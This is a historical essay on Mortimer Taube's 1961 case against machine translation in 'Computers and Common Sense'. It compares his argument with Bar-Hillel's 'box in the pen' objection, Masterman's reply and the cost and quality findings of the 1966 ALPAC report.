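# Mortimer Taube's case against machine translation in Computers and Common Sense

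## Early machine translation and Bar-Hillel's objection, 1949–1960

Mortimer Taube (1910–1965) was an American philosopher and librarian who argued that computers could not translate. He took a doctorate in philosophy at Berkeley in 1935 (Bardi 2024, *Mortimer Taube's Critique of AI*) but became known for coordinate indexing, which labels each document with several single terms that a searcher can combine in any order. He did not oppose machines in general, and in 1952 he founded Documentation Incorporated, which worked on mechanized retrieval and served NASA and the US Air Force (Vieira and Karpinski 2024, *Mortimer Taube and his legacy*). In *Computers and Common Sense* (1961), he held that translation depends on meaning, and that nobody can reduce meaning to formal rules, which a machine applies by the shape of the symbols alone.

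Machine translation, which Taube's contemporaries called mechanical translation, is the use of computers to translate text from one human language into another. The field was about twelve years old when Taube's book came out, and one of its own researchers, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, was already a severe critic of it.

### Weaver's memorandum and the first systems

Machine translation grew out of a memorandum, *Translation*, that Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, sent to some two hundred acquaintances in July 1949. In it, Weaver (1949) reported that two years earlier he had suggested to Norbert Wiener of MIT that a Russian article was really an English one in code, so the new methods of code-breaking might work on it. Wiener answered that the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague. Weaver was "disappointed but not surprised" and kept pursuing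 the idea.

Weaver saw that the hard part was lexical ambiguity, one word having several meanings. He imagined someone reading a book through a mask with a hole one word wide. If the word is "fast", the reader can't tell whether it means rapid or motionless. Weaver argued that if the hole is widened to show N words on either side, and N is large enough, the meaning of the middle word is settled, since anyone who has read a whole well-written book knows what its middle word means. The practical question was how small N could be. He also cited a theorem about the deductive powers of machines, which he took to show that the problem was formally solvable so far as language is logical, and he suggested looking for structures common to all languages. His promises were fairly modest. He wrote that "perfect" translation was almost surely out of reach, but that a process with some stated percentage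 of error was almost surely attainable.

Andrew Booth and Richard Richens, in England, made the earliest working proposal, an even more modest plan to mechanize a dictionary. Their machine would look for a word exactly as it appeared in the text. If it found nothing, it would drop the last letter and try again until a stem matched, then look up the dropped letters in a separate table of endings. Given "running", it would find "run" and then work out how the ending changes it. They left multiple meanings, idiom and word order for later, and later researchers tackled these mostly by writing grammar rules by hand.

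The public first saw a machine translation system on 7 January 1954, at a demonstration that Leon Dostert of Georgetown University had arranged with IBM at its New York headquarters. Hutchins reports in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that the system used six rules, a vocabulary of 250 stems and endings, and a little over sixty Russian sentences that the team had selected beforehand, most of them about organic chemistry. Following the rules, the machine either left the words in order, swapped them, or picked one of two English equivalents by checking a code on a neighbouring word.

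In one case, the machine chose correctly between two meanings of a Russian stem by comparing numbers. The stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle". Hutchins explains in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* that its dictionary entry carried the code 121, which sent the machine to the next entry to look for a 221 or a 222. In *ugla*, the next entry was the ending *-a*, which carried 222, so the machine took the second equivalent, "angle". From *uglya* it got "coal".

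It worked because Russian happens to mark the difference in the ending. The demonstration also avoided negatives, questions and subordinate phrases. Critics later called it rigged. Hutchins is kinder, and his distinction between the chemistry sentences and the general-interest ones seems right. The team could have extended the chemistry sentences with new dictionary entries, so that part was a genuine small prototype. The general-interest sentences, which reporters liked to quote, depended mainly on entries written for those sentences alone.

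None of this dampened the press's enthusiasm. Dostert forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" machines might be converting meaning between several languages in important fields, and guessed that a hundred rules would govern 20,000 words. The *New York Herald Tribune* went further, reporting that a machine would eventually handle a passage about a woman who taxied her plane on the apron and then went home to do housework, choosing the right sense of "taxi" and of "apron". Hutchins suspects that the reporter invented this example, but it fairly describes what a translating machine would have to do.

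Funding for machine translation grew during the 1950s. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) estimated that in June 1952 the field employed the equivalent of three full-time researchers worldwide, on about $10,000 a year. He estimated that in 1958 the United States spent about $1.5 million on related research, and that some 150 people worked on it full or part time.

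### The box in the pen

MIT hired Bar-Hillel in 1951 to survey the prospects for machine translation, and he convened the field's first conference the following year. In the autumn of 1958 he toured nearly all the major American centres, and in February 1959 he delivered a critical survey, *Report on the State of Machine Translation in the United States*, to the US Office of Naval Research. People cite the expanded version of 1960.

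Bar-Hillel used the term fully automatic high-quality translation, or FAHQT, for machine output as good as an average qualified translator's, with no human help before or after. He denied that machines would reach this standard. It allowed for errors, since human translators make mistakes too and he said he was comparing averages. He also accepted that rougher output would do in many situations.

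Bar-Hillel presented what he regarded as a proof in an appendix of a few pages, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). His example is the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story in which a small boy named John looks for his toy box and finds it. Suppose that "pen" has just two meanings in English, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. A translator into almost any other language has to pick one. Every competent reader picks the playpen without noticing the choice, but Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same.

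Grammar doesn't settle the meaning of "pen", because the word is a singular noun after "in the" on both readings. Weaver's remedy was to look at more of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel thought this contained a hidden fallacy. The middle word of a book is unambiguous to someone who has read the book, but that person is an intelligent reader of the kind the author wrote for, and Weaver had put a computer in the reader's place without saying so. The reader of John's story knows roughly how big things are, and therefore that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a fountain pen. This fact is not in any of the sentences, so a machine could search the paragraph, or a whole book, without finding it.

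A machine might count the words "toy" and "little John" as evidence that "pen" means a playpen. Bar-Hillel had a second pair of sentences that bears on this method. A program that chooses a word's meaning from the words near it would translate "pen" in "The pen was in the inkstand" into French as *plume*, the writing tool, because "inkstand" is nearby. That is correct, but the program would also choose *plume* in "The inkstand was in the pen", which has the same words, and there it would be wrong. The example is a good one, though it defeats only methods that ignore word order.

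Colleagues who heard the argument usually asked why one should not simply give the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel replied that this would mean supplying it with a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary. He called the idea "utterly chimerical" on the grounds that the facts a person knows are in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that there are exactly eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People do not hold all these facts in memory but infer them when needed. He granted that a machine might make the same inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for getting it to make them when a person would.

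Bar-Hillel's argument is weaker than it first sounds. The chairs example shows that no one can list everything a person knows, but it does not show that a finite store of facts and some rules of inference would fall short, since one number and a little arithmetic yield every fact about the chairs that he mentions. The remaining problem is drawing the right inference at the right moment. On that, he described the state of the art in 1959 but did not prove that a solution was impossible. Sergei Nirenburg, who built knowledge-based translation systems decades later, took much the same view. In *Bar Hillel and Machine Translation* (1996), he accepted that a complete database of world knowledge is unattainable but replied that incomplete ones are still useful.

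Bar-Hillel was inconsistent about how much he had shown. In the survey he called FAHQT unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether", but in the appendix he called it "out of the question for the foreseeable future". In a passing comment on the group at MIT, he wrote that he did not believe a machine would ever produce high-quality translations consistently unless its program enabled it to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word". This left a slight possibility that a learning machine could do so. Two years later he described speculation about learning machines in translation as premature at best.

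Bar-Hillel's example also does not fully support his conclusion. He admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and was ready to believe that a whole scientific article might contain none. But he argued that as long as they sometimes occur, anyone who promises human quality must employ a person to check the output. By his own definition, this does not quite follow. If the standard is the average translator, who also makes mistakes, a machine that mistranslates a rare sentence could still meet it, depending on how often such sentences occur, which he had not measured.

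Bar-Hillel did have reasons for thinking that the rate of ambiguity in general was high. He estimated that, with every method then available, an average twenty-word sentence from a Russian scientific article would still contain at least five or six words with more than one possible English rendering. He warned that large reductions in the number of possible renderings could be misleading. Cutting a sentence's possible renderings from tens of thousands to about eighty could still leave four words with three renderings each, and those might be the difficult four. He expected the last fifth of the work to take many times the effort of the first four-fifths, and a few per cent to remain impossible.

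Bar-Hillel thought the problem extended beyond sentences about toy boxes. In *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962), he gave the example "slow neutrons and protons". Grammatically, "slow" could apply to the neutrons alone or to the protons as well, but a physicist will usually know which the writer meant.

### Against frequencies, for post-editors

When a machine could not settle the meaning of a word, it could guess by printing the most frequent translation, which would be right most of the time. Several groups were drifting towards this approach, with "95%" as a kind of slogan. Bar-Hillel thought it dangerous because a smooth, grammatical sentence gives readers few clues that it is wrong, and they might act on it. He said the result would be "low quality in a misleading and soothing disguise". He wrote that a machine should never decide on frequency alone, even where the frequencies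 were reliable.

Bar-Hillel also had broader doubts about statistics. He traced their popularity to the early 1950s, when many people expected the statistical theory of communication to solve most problems of language, and he thought researchers were spending valuable time on counts whose use for translation nobody had explained. He was equally sceptical of the "empirical approach" of groups such as the one at the RAND Corporation, which distrusted existing grammars and wanted to work out the rules afresh from a large body of text. He pointed out that existing grammars and dictionaries were already based on far more text than any of these groups had collected. This objection is hard to fault given the means available in 1959, but it depended on how much text people could process, which was bound to change.

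Bar-Hillel wanted a partnership between the machine and a post-editor, a person who corrects the machine's draft. The draft did not need to be smooth. When the machine could not resolve an ambiguity, it should print several renderings and let the editor choose. When it printed a single grammatical sentence, the editor should be able to trust it about as much as a qualified translator's. Research could then gradually move work from the editor to the machine as costs allowed. Costs were tight, since human translation from Russian cost between one and three cents a word, and typing the Russian onto punched cards alone might cost half a cent a word.

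In 1960 Bar-Hillel thought that commercial centres combining machine translation with human editing had a serious chance within a few years. By 1962 he said that no such combination was economically feasible yet. He also disliked leaving the machine's draft unedited, and used a rough calculation to show why. If a hundred scientists each take twelve minutes to read a page of raw machine translation, but would take six to read a human translation, the machine saves a translator up to two hours and wastes ten hours of the scientists' time.

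### Masterman's reply

The first full answer came within months, from the philosopher Margaret Masterman of the Cambridge Language Research Unit. The unit was building a translation method around a thesaurus, a classification of words by topic. Masterman (1959), in *Fictitious Sentences in Language*, began by saying that English speakers do not understand the test sentence. She called it stilted, the work of a logician writing in a foreign language, and said he had made it by reversing an ordinary sentence, "The pen is in the box". She had searched real texts for such a reversal and found none.

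She thought a fair counter-example should come from an actual text, with at least a page of context, and should first be tested to see whether people could translate it. Many simple-looking sentences fail that test, and she invited her readers to try translating "he shot the wrong woman" into French. The counter-example would also have to reveal an inconsistency in the machine's method, not just an omission. She added that the thesaurus method could take account of the word "in" and the structure of the clause, so it need not mistranslate the inkstand example.

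Her complaint about intelligibility is weak, since she conceded that she or Bar-Hillel could probably construct a similar sentence that people would readily understand. Her demand for real texts is stronger, because he had admitted that he did not know how often the problem arises. He had offered to show printed Russian sentences that no program then in prospect could handle, but those examples would not establish how common the problem was.

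She also defended a different goal, "Fully-Automatised Reasonably Idiomatic Machine Translation". This conceded a good deal to Bar-Hillel, who had never denied that a machine could produce something useful below the standard of a human translator. Someone could consistently accept both his conclusion about FAHQT and her hopes for reasonably idiomatic output.

Her positive proposal does engage with him. She thought he treated language as a logical calculus, as the philosopher Rudolf Carnap did, whereas Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work had shown it to be a mass of contexts in which people use words. Her advice was to "turn your machine not into a mathematician, but into a sociologist". A new or odd sentence normally comes with familiar ones that prepare the reader, and a machine could look for those. To show how, she wrote a longer story in which a child psychiatrist tells of John, his boxes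 and an overturned inkstand. The machine would list the most frequent words and phrases, find "in the pen" among them, and translate it throughout in the sense that was correct at its first appearance.

The procedure carries a correct choice of meaning forward through a text, but Bar-Hillel asked how the machine makes that choice when the word first appears. In Masterman's story, the machine can use the word "play-pen", which she put in shortly before. Bar-Hillel's four sentences contain no such word. Masterman had also insisted on naturally occurring text, but she wrote the context herself because nobody else would.

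She offered the opening paragraph of Caesar's *Gallic War* as a better counter-example than any of Bar-Hillel's, because she believed its inversions and omitted words would defeat every translation program then in existence. A punched-card analysis of the same paragraph, using a thesaurus made for the purpose, had worked surprisingly well. This convinced her that only a thesaurus method, extended to cover as much grammar and syntax as it could, had any chance of translating the basic sense of such a passage. Her result for one paragraph was enough to keep the question open, but it did not show that a machine could recognize "pen" as a playpen in Bar-Hillel's example.

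## Taube's argument of 1961 and how it differs from Bar-Hillel's

Taube was an outsider to machine translation, and it was only one of his targets. *Computers and Common Sense* (Taube, 1961) has one chapter out of eight on "mechanical translation". Other chapters deal with learning machines, the claims of linguists, and the relation between people and machines, including in defence systems. He spread his case against machine translation over several of them.

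The most compact statement of the case comes from a reviewer, G. Jahoda of Esso Research and Engineering. Jahoda (1962), in *Machine Translation*, took only a few sentences to summarize it for *College and Research Libraries*. With the assumption about machines spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A machine can carry out only formal procedures.
2. To translate language A into language B, it therefore needs both languages reduced to formal elements.
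3. It also needs a one-to-one relation between the elements of A and the elements of B.
4. Neither condition holds.
5. So machines cannot translate.

If the first four steps are true, the conclusion follows. Taube even had more than he needed, since the failure of either condition would be enough.

Bar-Hillel explained in *Four Lectures on Algebraic Linguistics and Machine Translation* (1962) that a formal procedure can use the order of symbols as well as their shape. A procedure for English could use the fact that "pen" comes after "the", but it could use the fact that pens write only if someone had put that into symbols too.

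Some researchers did describe translation in the terms Taube attacked. Richard Richens, who had helped to design the early mechanical dictionary, presented *Tigris and Euphrates* (Richens, 1959) at a London symposium in 1958. He treated translation as "a species of formal transformation of symbols" and counted mental concepts as symbols too. In his scheme, a symbol may stand for another symbol, and the chain ends in things that stand for nothing further.

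The English verb "know" shows how a one-to-one relation between the words of two languages can fail, though the example is not Taube's. French uses *savoir* for knowing a fact and *connaître* for being acquainted with a person or place. A machine that replaced every English word with a single French equivalent could not translate both senses correctly.

### Meaning as a continuum

Taube's most basic reason for denying that languages reduce to formal elements was his view of meaning, set out in his last chapter, "Meaning as a Continuum". According to Bardi, he held that nobody can reduce meaning to a number or a logical unit, because it belongs first to experience and only then to logic.

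Taube's example was the sentence "this stone is grey". He thought its meaning includes both the stone's colour and the colours it might have had but doesn't, such as brown and white. These alternatives form a "penumbra" of relevant meanings around the sentence. He wrote that everyone recognizes such backgrounds in aesthetic experience, but that people tend to neglect them when they only want to know whether a sentence is true. Logicians select certain formal relations between sentences and leave out the rest. Taube complained that formalists then mistake this selection for the whole of reality. His terms, such as "prehension" and "actual entities", come from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who had called this kind of mistake the fallacy of misplaced concreteness.

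Colour words suggest how the point might apply to translation. Russian has no single everyday word for blue, so speakers must choose between *siniy*, roughly dark blue, and *goluboy*, roughly light blue. Calling a car *siniy* therefore rules out light blue, while calling it blue in English does not. On Taube's view the two sentences differ in meaning, although either could be a good translation of the other.

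Taube had some support from other philosophers. Bardi lists W. V. Quine among the writers whose problems the book takes up, and Quine had argued in 1951 that nobody could explain sameness of meaning without circularity. If sameness of meaning is unclear even within English, a list matching Russian elements to English ones is hard to justify.

Linguists were supposed to supply the formal elements, and Taube devoted his fifth chapter to their claims. The most ambitious new theory was Noam Chomsky's transformational grammar, which derives complicated sentences from simple ones by operations such as turning the active into the passive. Bar-Hillel admired it, but he wrote in 1960 that no language yet had such a grammar in anything like complete form. Simpler grammars had a different problem. Bar-Hillel wrote in 1962 that the better linguists understood a language, the more rules they needed, until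 the number became "truly astronomic". One of the best programs of the time had recently taken twelve minutes, and cost about $100, to find every grammatical analysis of one 35-word sentence. Its designers cut the time to about a minute, but the program still could not identify the correct analysis.

All this supports Taube's claim that nobody had reduced a language to formal elements, but it doesn't show that nobody could. On Jahoda's account, Taube concluded from the failure of past attempts and the poor prospects of future ones that mechanization was impossible. Only the theory of meaning could justify such a big step.

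### What counts as formal

A formal procedure, in the narrow sense, consists of written rules about meaning, such as a list of the senses of "pen" with the conditions for choosing each. In the broad sense, it is any procedure a computer can run, whether or not a linguist would recognize its steps as having anything to do with meaning.

In the broad sense of "formal", machines can carry out only formal procedures, more or less by definition. But then Taube had to show that no computable procedure turns Russian articles into good English ones, and the point about grey stones doesn't show that. In the narrow sense, his doubts about formalizing a language are much more plausible, but machines are not confined to procedures that are formal in that sense. Taube needed a single sense of "formal" that makes both claims true, and there does not seem to be one.

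Minsky (1967), in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas*, attacked an assumption similar to Taube's. He called it a "widespread superstition" that nobody can program a task without an extremely clear and precise idea of what the machine should do and how. He granted that this is true in one sense but said it is false in another. The natural reading is that a programmer must write exact instructions but can do so without an exact understanding of the task.

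Taube's remarks on chess suggest that he was thinking of written rules. He distinguished learning the rules of chess from learning to play it, and held that no machine could learn to play. Jahoda reports that he thought formalizing a forty-move game would take 10<sup>120</sup> instructions. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had given the same figure in 1950 for the number of possible games of that length, so Taube seems to have pictured a machine with a separate instruction for every line of play. Chess programs instead examine a tiny part of the possibilities and estimate the rest. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules and, by playing against itself, learned to play better than any human.

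In 1961 there was much less evidence against Taube's view. Arthur Samuel had written a program that got better at checkers with practice, but, as Bar-Hillel pointed out, Samuel had supplied the strategies himself and the program only changed their ranking. It never discovered a rule or added a strategy. Bar-Hillel thought it would be "disastrous to extrapolate" from this to translation. Taube therefore had good reason to doubt that a learning machine would translate soon, but he put no time limit on his conclusion.

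Continuity alone does not prevent a computer from handling something either. Temperature varies continuously, and computers handle it by using numbers that are close enough. Taube would presumably have answered that meaning, unlike temperature, has no scale. That is a fair objection to measuring meaning, but a translating machine has to produce an acceptable sentence, and it might do so without measuring meaning correctly or at all.

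### Whether translation needs a one-to-one match

Machine translation researchers had given up matching words one to one well before Taube wrote. Even the 1954 demonstration system chose between two English equivalents by checking a code on a neighbouring word. A similar rule can translate many uses of "know" into French. The machine can use *savoir* before a clause, as in "I know that she left", and *connaître* before a person's name, as in "I know Anna". In "I know the answer", either verb is acceptable.

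The machine needs a procedure that gives one acceptable French sentence for each English sentence in its context. Mathematicians call such a procedure a function, and a function does not have to be one-to-one, so two English sentences can share a French translation. If an English sentence has several good translations, the machine prints one of them.

Human translators would fail Taube's condition too. If they met it, someone could translate a novel into French and back and recover the original word for word. Taube's best defence is that people do not need the match the condition requires, because they understand a sentence and express its meaning afresh, whereas a machine has only the match to work with. But this defence shows only that the machine's procedure must take account of enough of the context. In his toy-box example, Bar-Hillel asked whether the context contains enough information.

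Bar-Hillel had also considered a one-to-one match, in an appendix on grammar, but gave it a much smaller role. He imagined two languages whose simple sentences correspond in meaning and whose transformations also correspond, so that applying matching transformations to matching sentences always gives sentences with the same meaning. Translation between them would be relatively simple to mechanize. He saw little hope of finding such a match between languages that are not closely related, but he reported great progress with the syntax of several language pairs, including Russian to English. For him, a one-to-one match would have made the work easier, but its absence did not rule the work out.

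### "Not shown impossible"

Taube also complained, in his second chapter, "Possibility as a Guide to Research Activity", about researchers who treat the lack of proof that something is impossible as a reason to pursue it. This complaint does not depend on any theory of meaning. In a passage that Bardi quotes, Taube wrote that science "becomes indistinguishable from superstition" once reputable scientists accept explanations merely because nothing forbids them.

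Bar-Hillel's survey contains several cases that fit. Victor Yngve, who ran the MIT group, wrote that some people in the field believed machines would "eventually" translate without human help, but he did not say when. In August 1957 Erwin Reifler of the University of Washington expected that within about two years a machine would be able to read a whole printed page at a glance. In 1959 a reliable print reader was still five years away by the best estimates. At Georgetown, a team under Ariadne Lukjanow claimed that its method for translating Russian chemical texts was already fully automatic and of high quality. In a demonstration, the machine mostly translated material the team had prepared in advance. When it was given a text they had only partly prepared, some of the output was ungrammatical.

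Taube was right that researchers who want large sums of public money should offer more than the absence of a disproof. But it is normal to do research on something when all anyone can say is that it hasn't been shown to be impossible. Taube also had no need to ask for evidence of progress if his main argument works, because he had then shown machine translation to be impossible, though the request still stands if the argument fails.

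### Two different obstacles

By 1961 Bar-Hillel, the field's best-known critic, had already declared its main goal out of reach. Taube knew his work, and Bardi names Bar-Hillel among the writers Taube's book engages with. Bar-Hillel's verdict was useful support because he had worked on machine translation full time. But his reason, that machines lack the knowledge readers bring to a text, plays no part in the premises Jahoda lists.

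In the toy-box example, the two meanings of "pen" are distinct, and the machine lacks only a fact about sizes. If someone could supply that fact and get the machine to use it at the right moment, Bar-Hillel would have no objection to that sentence. Taube would still object, because he did not think that meaning comes in separate units that a machine could choose between. His theory is more radical than Bar-Hillel's, but it explains less about why a machine would get this sentence wrong.

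Taube's claim was also broader than Bar-Hillel's, which was only that a machine working alone could not match an average qualified translator. Taube denied that machines could translate, and Jahoda took him to imply the same about abstracting and indexing. Taken literally, Taube's claim is hard to reconcile with the crude systems of the 1950s, whose output often let an expert reader follow a Russian paper. Taube could reply that such output was not translation, and Bar-Hillel himself thought it barely deserved the name, but then the disagreement is partly about what counts as translation.

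Taube argued from the nature of machines and of meaning, so his conclusion, if sound, holds for every future machine. Bar-Hillel argued from examples and from what he had seen in the laboratories, and his case allowed for tests. He proposed two ways to check a claim like Lukjanow's. An outside agency could choose a large and varied set of texts and compare the machine's translations with a qualified translator's, or the group behind the claim could publish its whole program.

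In July 1962, at a NATO summer school in Venice, Bar-Hillel moved closer to Taube's position. He listed five things that a good human translator needs: mastery of each of the two languages, general background knowledge, expertise in the subject, and intelligence. He had never expected computers to have the background knowledge or the expertise, but he had hoped that authors might unintentionally leave enough formal clues in their texts for a machine to translate without understanding. "It just didn't turn out this way," he said. He now also dismissed learning machines, and called the distance from manipulating symbols to understanding language "enormous".

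This sounds a good deal like Taube, but the grounds differ. The facts could have borne out Bar-Hillel's hope about formal clues, though he thought they had not. His argument against learning machines was biological. Children master the grammar of their language by the age of four or five, from a few hundred thousand utterances at most, because evolution has given them a brain built for it. He advised people to forget about teaching a computer grammar until they could start it in a state at least functionally similar to a newborn's. A machine could in principle meet that very demanding condition, whereas Taube's premises offer no condition that a machine could meet.

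In 1960 Bar-Hillel wanted funding to go instead to a reliable print reader, better dictionaries, and experiments to find the best division of labour between the machine and a human editor. He was also interested in small jobs for the typist, such as marking which dots were full stops, which was surprisingly hard for a machine to determine. By 1962 he thought that the money then going to machine translation would do more good in other fields. Taube's advice, as Bardi describes it, was mainly negative: public money should not go to speculative research at the expense of more pressing needs. His own business in coordinate indexing suggests what he thought machines were good for. In that system, a person can decide what a document is about, and the machine then only has to combine the terms.

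### Reviews and later scholarship

Jahoda found the book interesting and often amusing, but its tone made him doubt Taube's detachment, which he considered essential in a critic. He thought Taube suspected as much himself. In his introduction, Taube had admitted that his argument sometimes became devious and hard to follow, with the excuse that "if the fox twists and turns, so must the hound". Jahoda also remarked that, on an unsophisticated reading, the book reassured librarians that computers would not take their jobs. He still expected it to stimulate work on important problems. *Computers and common sense* (Cass and Gull, 1962) reviewed the book in *American Documentation*, a journal of Taube's own profession. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, agreed with Taube that science should face the same kind of criticism as the arts.

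Historians have recently returned to the book, mostly for reasons other than translation. Garvey (2021), in *The "General Problem Solver" Does Not Exist*, describes it as largely forgotten and concentrates on Taube's attack on the General Problem Solver, an early AI program. He values Taube as an information-business insider who criticized AI on behalf of the public, and concludes that much of the criticism is still relevant despite technical changes. That may well be true of what Taube wrote about how researchers build up belief in "thinking machines", but it does not support his premises about translation, which have to be judged by what machines can do.

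Bardi goes further and compares Taube with Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. On this reading, Taube objected that AI researchers relied on claims nobody could test. The comparison fits translation badly, because Lukjanow's claim about Russian chemistry was easy to test in principle. Bar-Hillel was confident that anyone with the full details of her program could find a sentence to refute the claim within a week, but her group had not released those details.

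## The ALPAC report of 1966 and what Taube had anticipated

Bar-Hillel had suggested that an outside body choose texts and compare machine translations of them with human ones. Five years after Taube's book, the US government received something close to this in *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of its Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC).

The Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had been funding machine translation for about a decade. In October 1963 the Foundation's director, on behalf of all three, asked the National Academy of Sciences to form a committee to advise them on further research and development. The committee first met in April 1964, under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The members who served to the end were John Carroll, a psychologist at Harvard; Eric Hamp, a linguist at Chicago;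 Alan Perlis, a computer scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology; David Hays of the RAND Corporation; and Anthony Oettinger of Harvard. The linguist Charles Hockett resigned in December 1964. Hays and Oettinger had both worked on machine translation, and Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, describes them as disillusioned with its progress.

The committee thought research on language processing could deserve public money either as challenging science or because it promised early practical gains. It decided that the agencies had backed machine translation mainly for practical reasons, so it studied translation as a whole, including who needed it and what it cost.

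### Translators, costs and delays

The committee found no shortage of translators. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government agency that bought translations from specialists working at home, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. About 500 translators had registered with the employment service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. Scientists could also learn to read Russian in their own field in 200 hours or less. The committee saw no sense in trying "to meet some nonexistent need through nonexistent machine translation".

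The ALPAC report defined machine translation as useful output with no human help, and held that nobody had yet produced this for general scientific text. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Ohio ran a system that turned about 100,000 words of Russian a day into English, but posteditors had to correct the drafts. This cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, against $40 for the division's own translators and $33 for outside contractors. The Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS) charged the equivalent of $21.60. The division's machine translations took an average of 109 days per document, mostly because of queues, post-editing and production, while JPRS promised 50 pages in 15 days.

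To compare methods, the committee imagined an agency whose analysts read 11 million words of Russian a year.

| Method | Estimated annual cost | Committee's rating |
|---|---|---|
| In-house translators | $440,000 | Good |
| Contract translators | $350,000 | Fair to good |
| JPRS | $240,000 | Fair |
| Raw machine output | $80,000, plus readers' extra time | Unsatisfactory |
| Post-edited machine output | $400,000 | Fair |
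| Human translation with machine aids | $310,000 | Excellent |

The committee offered these estimates "with diffidence". The figure for machine aids was especially rough, because it had no actual costs for them.

Raw output looks like a bargain in the table, but the committee also counted the readers' time, much as Bar-Hillel had done. It valued an analyst's hour at $10 and assumed that 1,000 words took 0.08 hours to read in a good translation and 0.16 hours in raw output. With N readers, the saving over JPRS, in dollars per 1,000 Russian words, was

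21.60 − 7.63 − 10 × N × (0.16 − 0.08).

This turns negative at 18 readers, and one agency routinely made 175 copies of a translation. The doubled reading time is questionable, because another study in the report found readers of raw output only 21 per cent slower. That figure would raise the break-even point to between 65 and 85 readers, still well below 175. The readers in that study also understood a good deal less.

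In a small trial of post-editing, twenty-three translators each translated one excerpt from a Russian book and corrected a machine's draft of another. They averaged 8.7 words a minute on both tasks. But post-editing reduced the output of the four fastest translators by 34 per cent and raised that of the four slowest by 37 per cent. The partnership that Bar-Hillel favoured therefore helped mainly slow translators, at least with drafts of this quality.

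The committee put federal spending on machine translation and related subjects at about $20 million over ten years. Hutchins thinks $12–13 million is more accurate for machine translation research in the United States, since the $20 million included work on computer equipment, other linguistic research and the committee's own budget.

### Measuring quality

The committee printed output from four systems translating the same Russian article on space biology. One system called guinea pigs "maritime piglets", which is close to the literal Russian. The Air Force's system wrote "cages of different fabrics" instead of cells of different tissues. The Russian word for "cell" can also mean "cage", and the word for "tissue" can also mean "fabric". The article's topic is enough to settle both choices, and the other three systems all chose "cells". The Air Force system's error is cruder than the one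 in Bar-Hillel's toy-box example and easier to repair.

Bar-Hillel had not known how often ambiguity would defeat a machine, and an IBM study in the report gives a partial answer. In four machine-translated articles, posteditors' corrections for multiple meanings and ambiguities amounted to roughly 6 to 11 per cent of the words. The study did not separate the cases that needed knowledge from outside the text.

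The main test of quality was an experiment by Carroll, a member of the committee. *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (Carroll, 1966) compared three human translations, one published and two dictated at speed, with three by machine. It used four passages from *Machine and Thought*, a Soviet book on cybernetics, one of them about the features of human behaviour that a machine cannot reproduce.

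Carroll drew 36 sentences at random from each passage and showed them out of context and in random order. Eighteen raters were Harvard science students who knew no Russian, and eighteen others read scientific Russian well. Nobody saw more than one translation of the same sentence. The raters first scored each sentence for intelligibility, from 1 ("hopelessly unintelligible") to 9 (perfectly clear, ordinary prose). They then read the original, or in the students' case a careful English translation of it, and scored its "informativeness", meaning how much it added to what they had understood. This scale ran from 0 to 9, and higher scores meant worse translations. A 1 meant that the original added nothing, and a 9 that it changed the meaning completely.

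The students gave the human translations average intelligibility scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. The translations ranked in the same order for informativeness, with the originals adding most to the machine versions. However, some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human-translated ones.

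The machines clearly failed to meet Bar-Hillel's standard of the average qualified translator. The result is limited because all the passages came from one book, but the comparison was otherwise fairly favorable to the machines, since two of the three human translators had worked in a hurry.

### The recommendations

The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" and recommended spending in two areas. The first was computational linguistics, including work on parsing, sentence generation, meaning and statistics, and experiments in translation with or without machines. The agencies should support this as science and not judge it by any foreseeable use in practical translation. The second area was the improvement of translation, where the committee listed nine subjects:

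1. practical methods of evaluating translations;
2. ways to speed up human translation;
3. the quality and cost of translations from different sources;
4. the use people make of translations, to avoid producing ones that nobody reads;
5. delays in the whole process, and ways to remove them;
6. the relative speed and cost of different kinds of machine-aided translation;
7. the adaptation of existing mechanized editing and production methods;
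8. the translation process as a whole;
9. adequate reference works for translators, including glossaries adapted from machine translation projects.

The committee was impressed by the machine aids at the West German armed forces' translation agency in Mannheim. A translator there underlined the difficult technical terms in a text, and a computer printed their German equivalents in the same order. In a small trial, translators without such a list took 66 per cent longer on average, and those who had one made a third fewer errors. Taube's indexing business had divided work between people and machines in a similar way.

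Some feared that the report would also end support for computational linguistics, so Pierce added a statement proposing $2.5–3 million a year for it, at four or five centres. That was more than the government had been spending on machine translation and related work, which averaged about $2 million a year.

The committee thought a sudden success in machine translation very unlikely, but wrote that nobody could guarantee against one. In 1973, the computational linguist Martin Kay stressed in *Automatic Translation of Natural Languages* that the committee had not ruled out translating machines for ever, and added that it had supported research that might bring them closer.

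### Anticipation and influence

Taube had predicted the outcome correctly in several respects. The systems of his day failed to produce good translations without human help. He had also objected to the field's publicity, and its own researchers came to agree. In *Automatic Translation of Languages Since 1960* (1971), Josselson, who worked on machine translation at Wayne State University, wrote that industry's exaggerated claims had misled both the public and government agencies. ALPAC was puzzled that agencies would pay to mechanize "a small and already economically depressed industry".

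The committee's reasons differed from Taube's, though. It argued from need, cost and measured quality rather than from the nature of meaning, and it said that a pressing need for machine translation might have changed its attitude. If human translators had been scarce and expensive, the committee might have given different advice, but Taube would still have reached the same conclusion.

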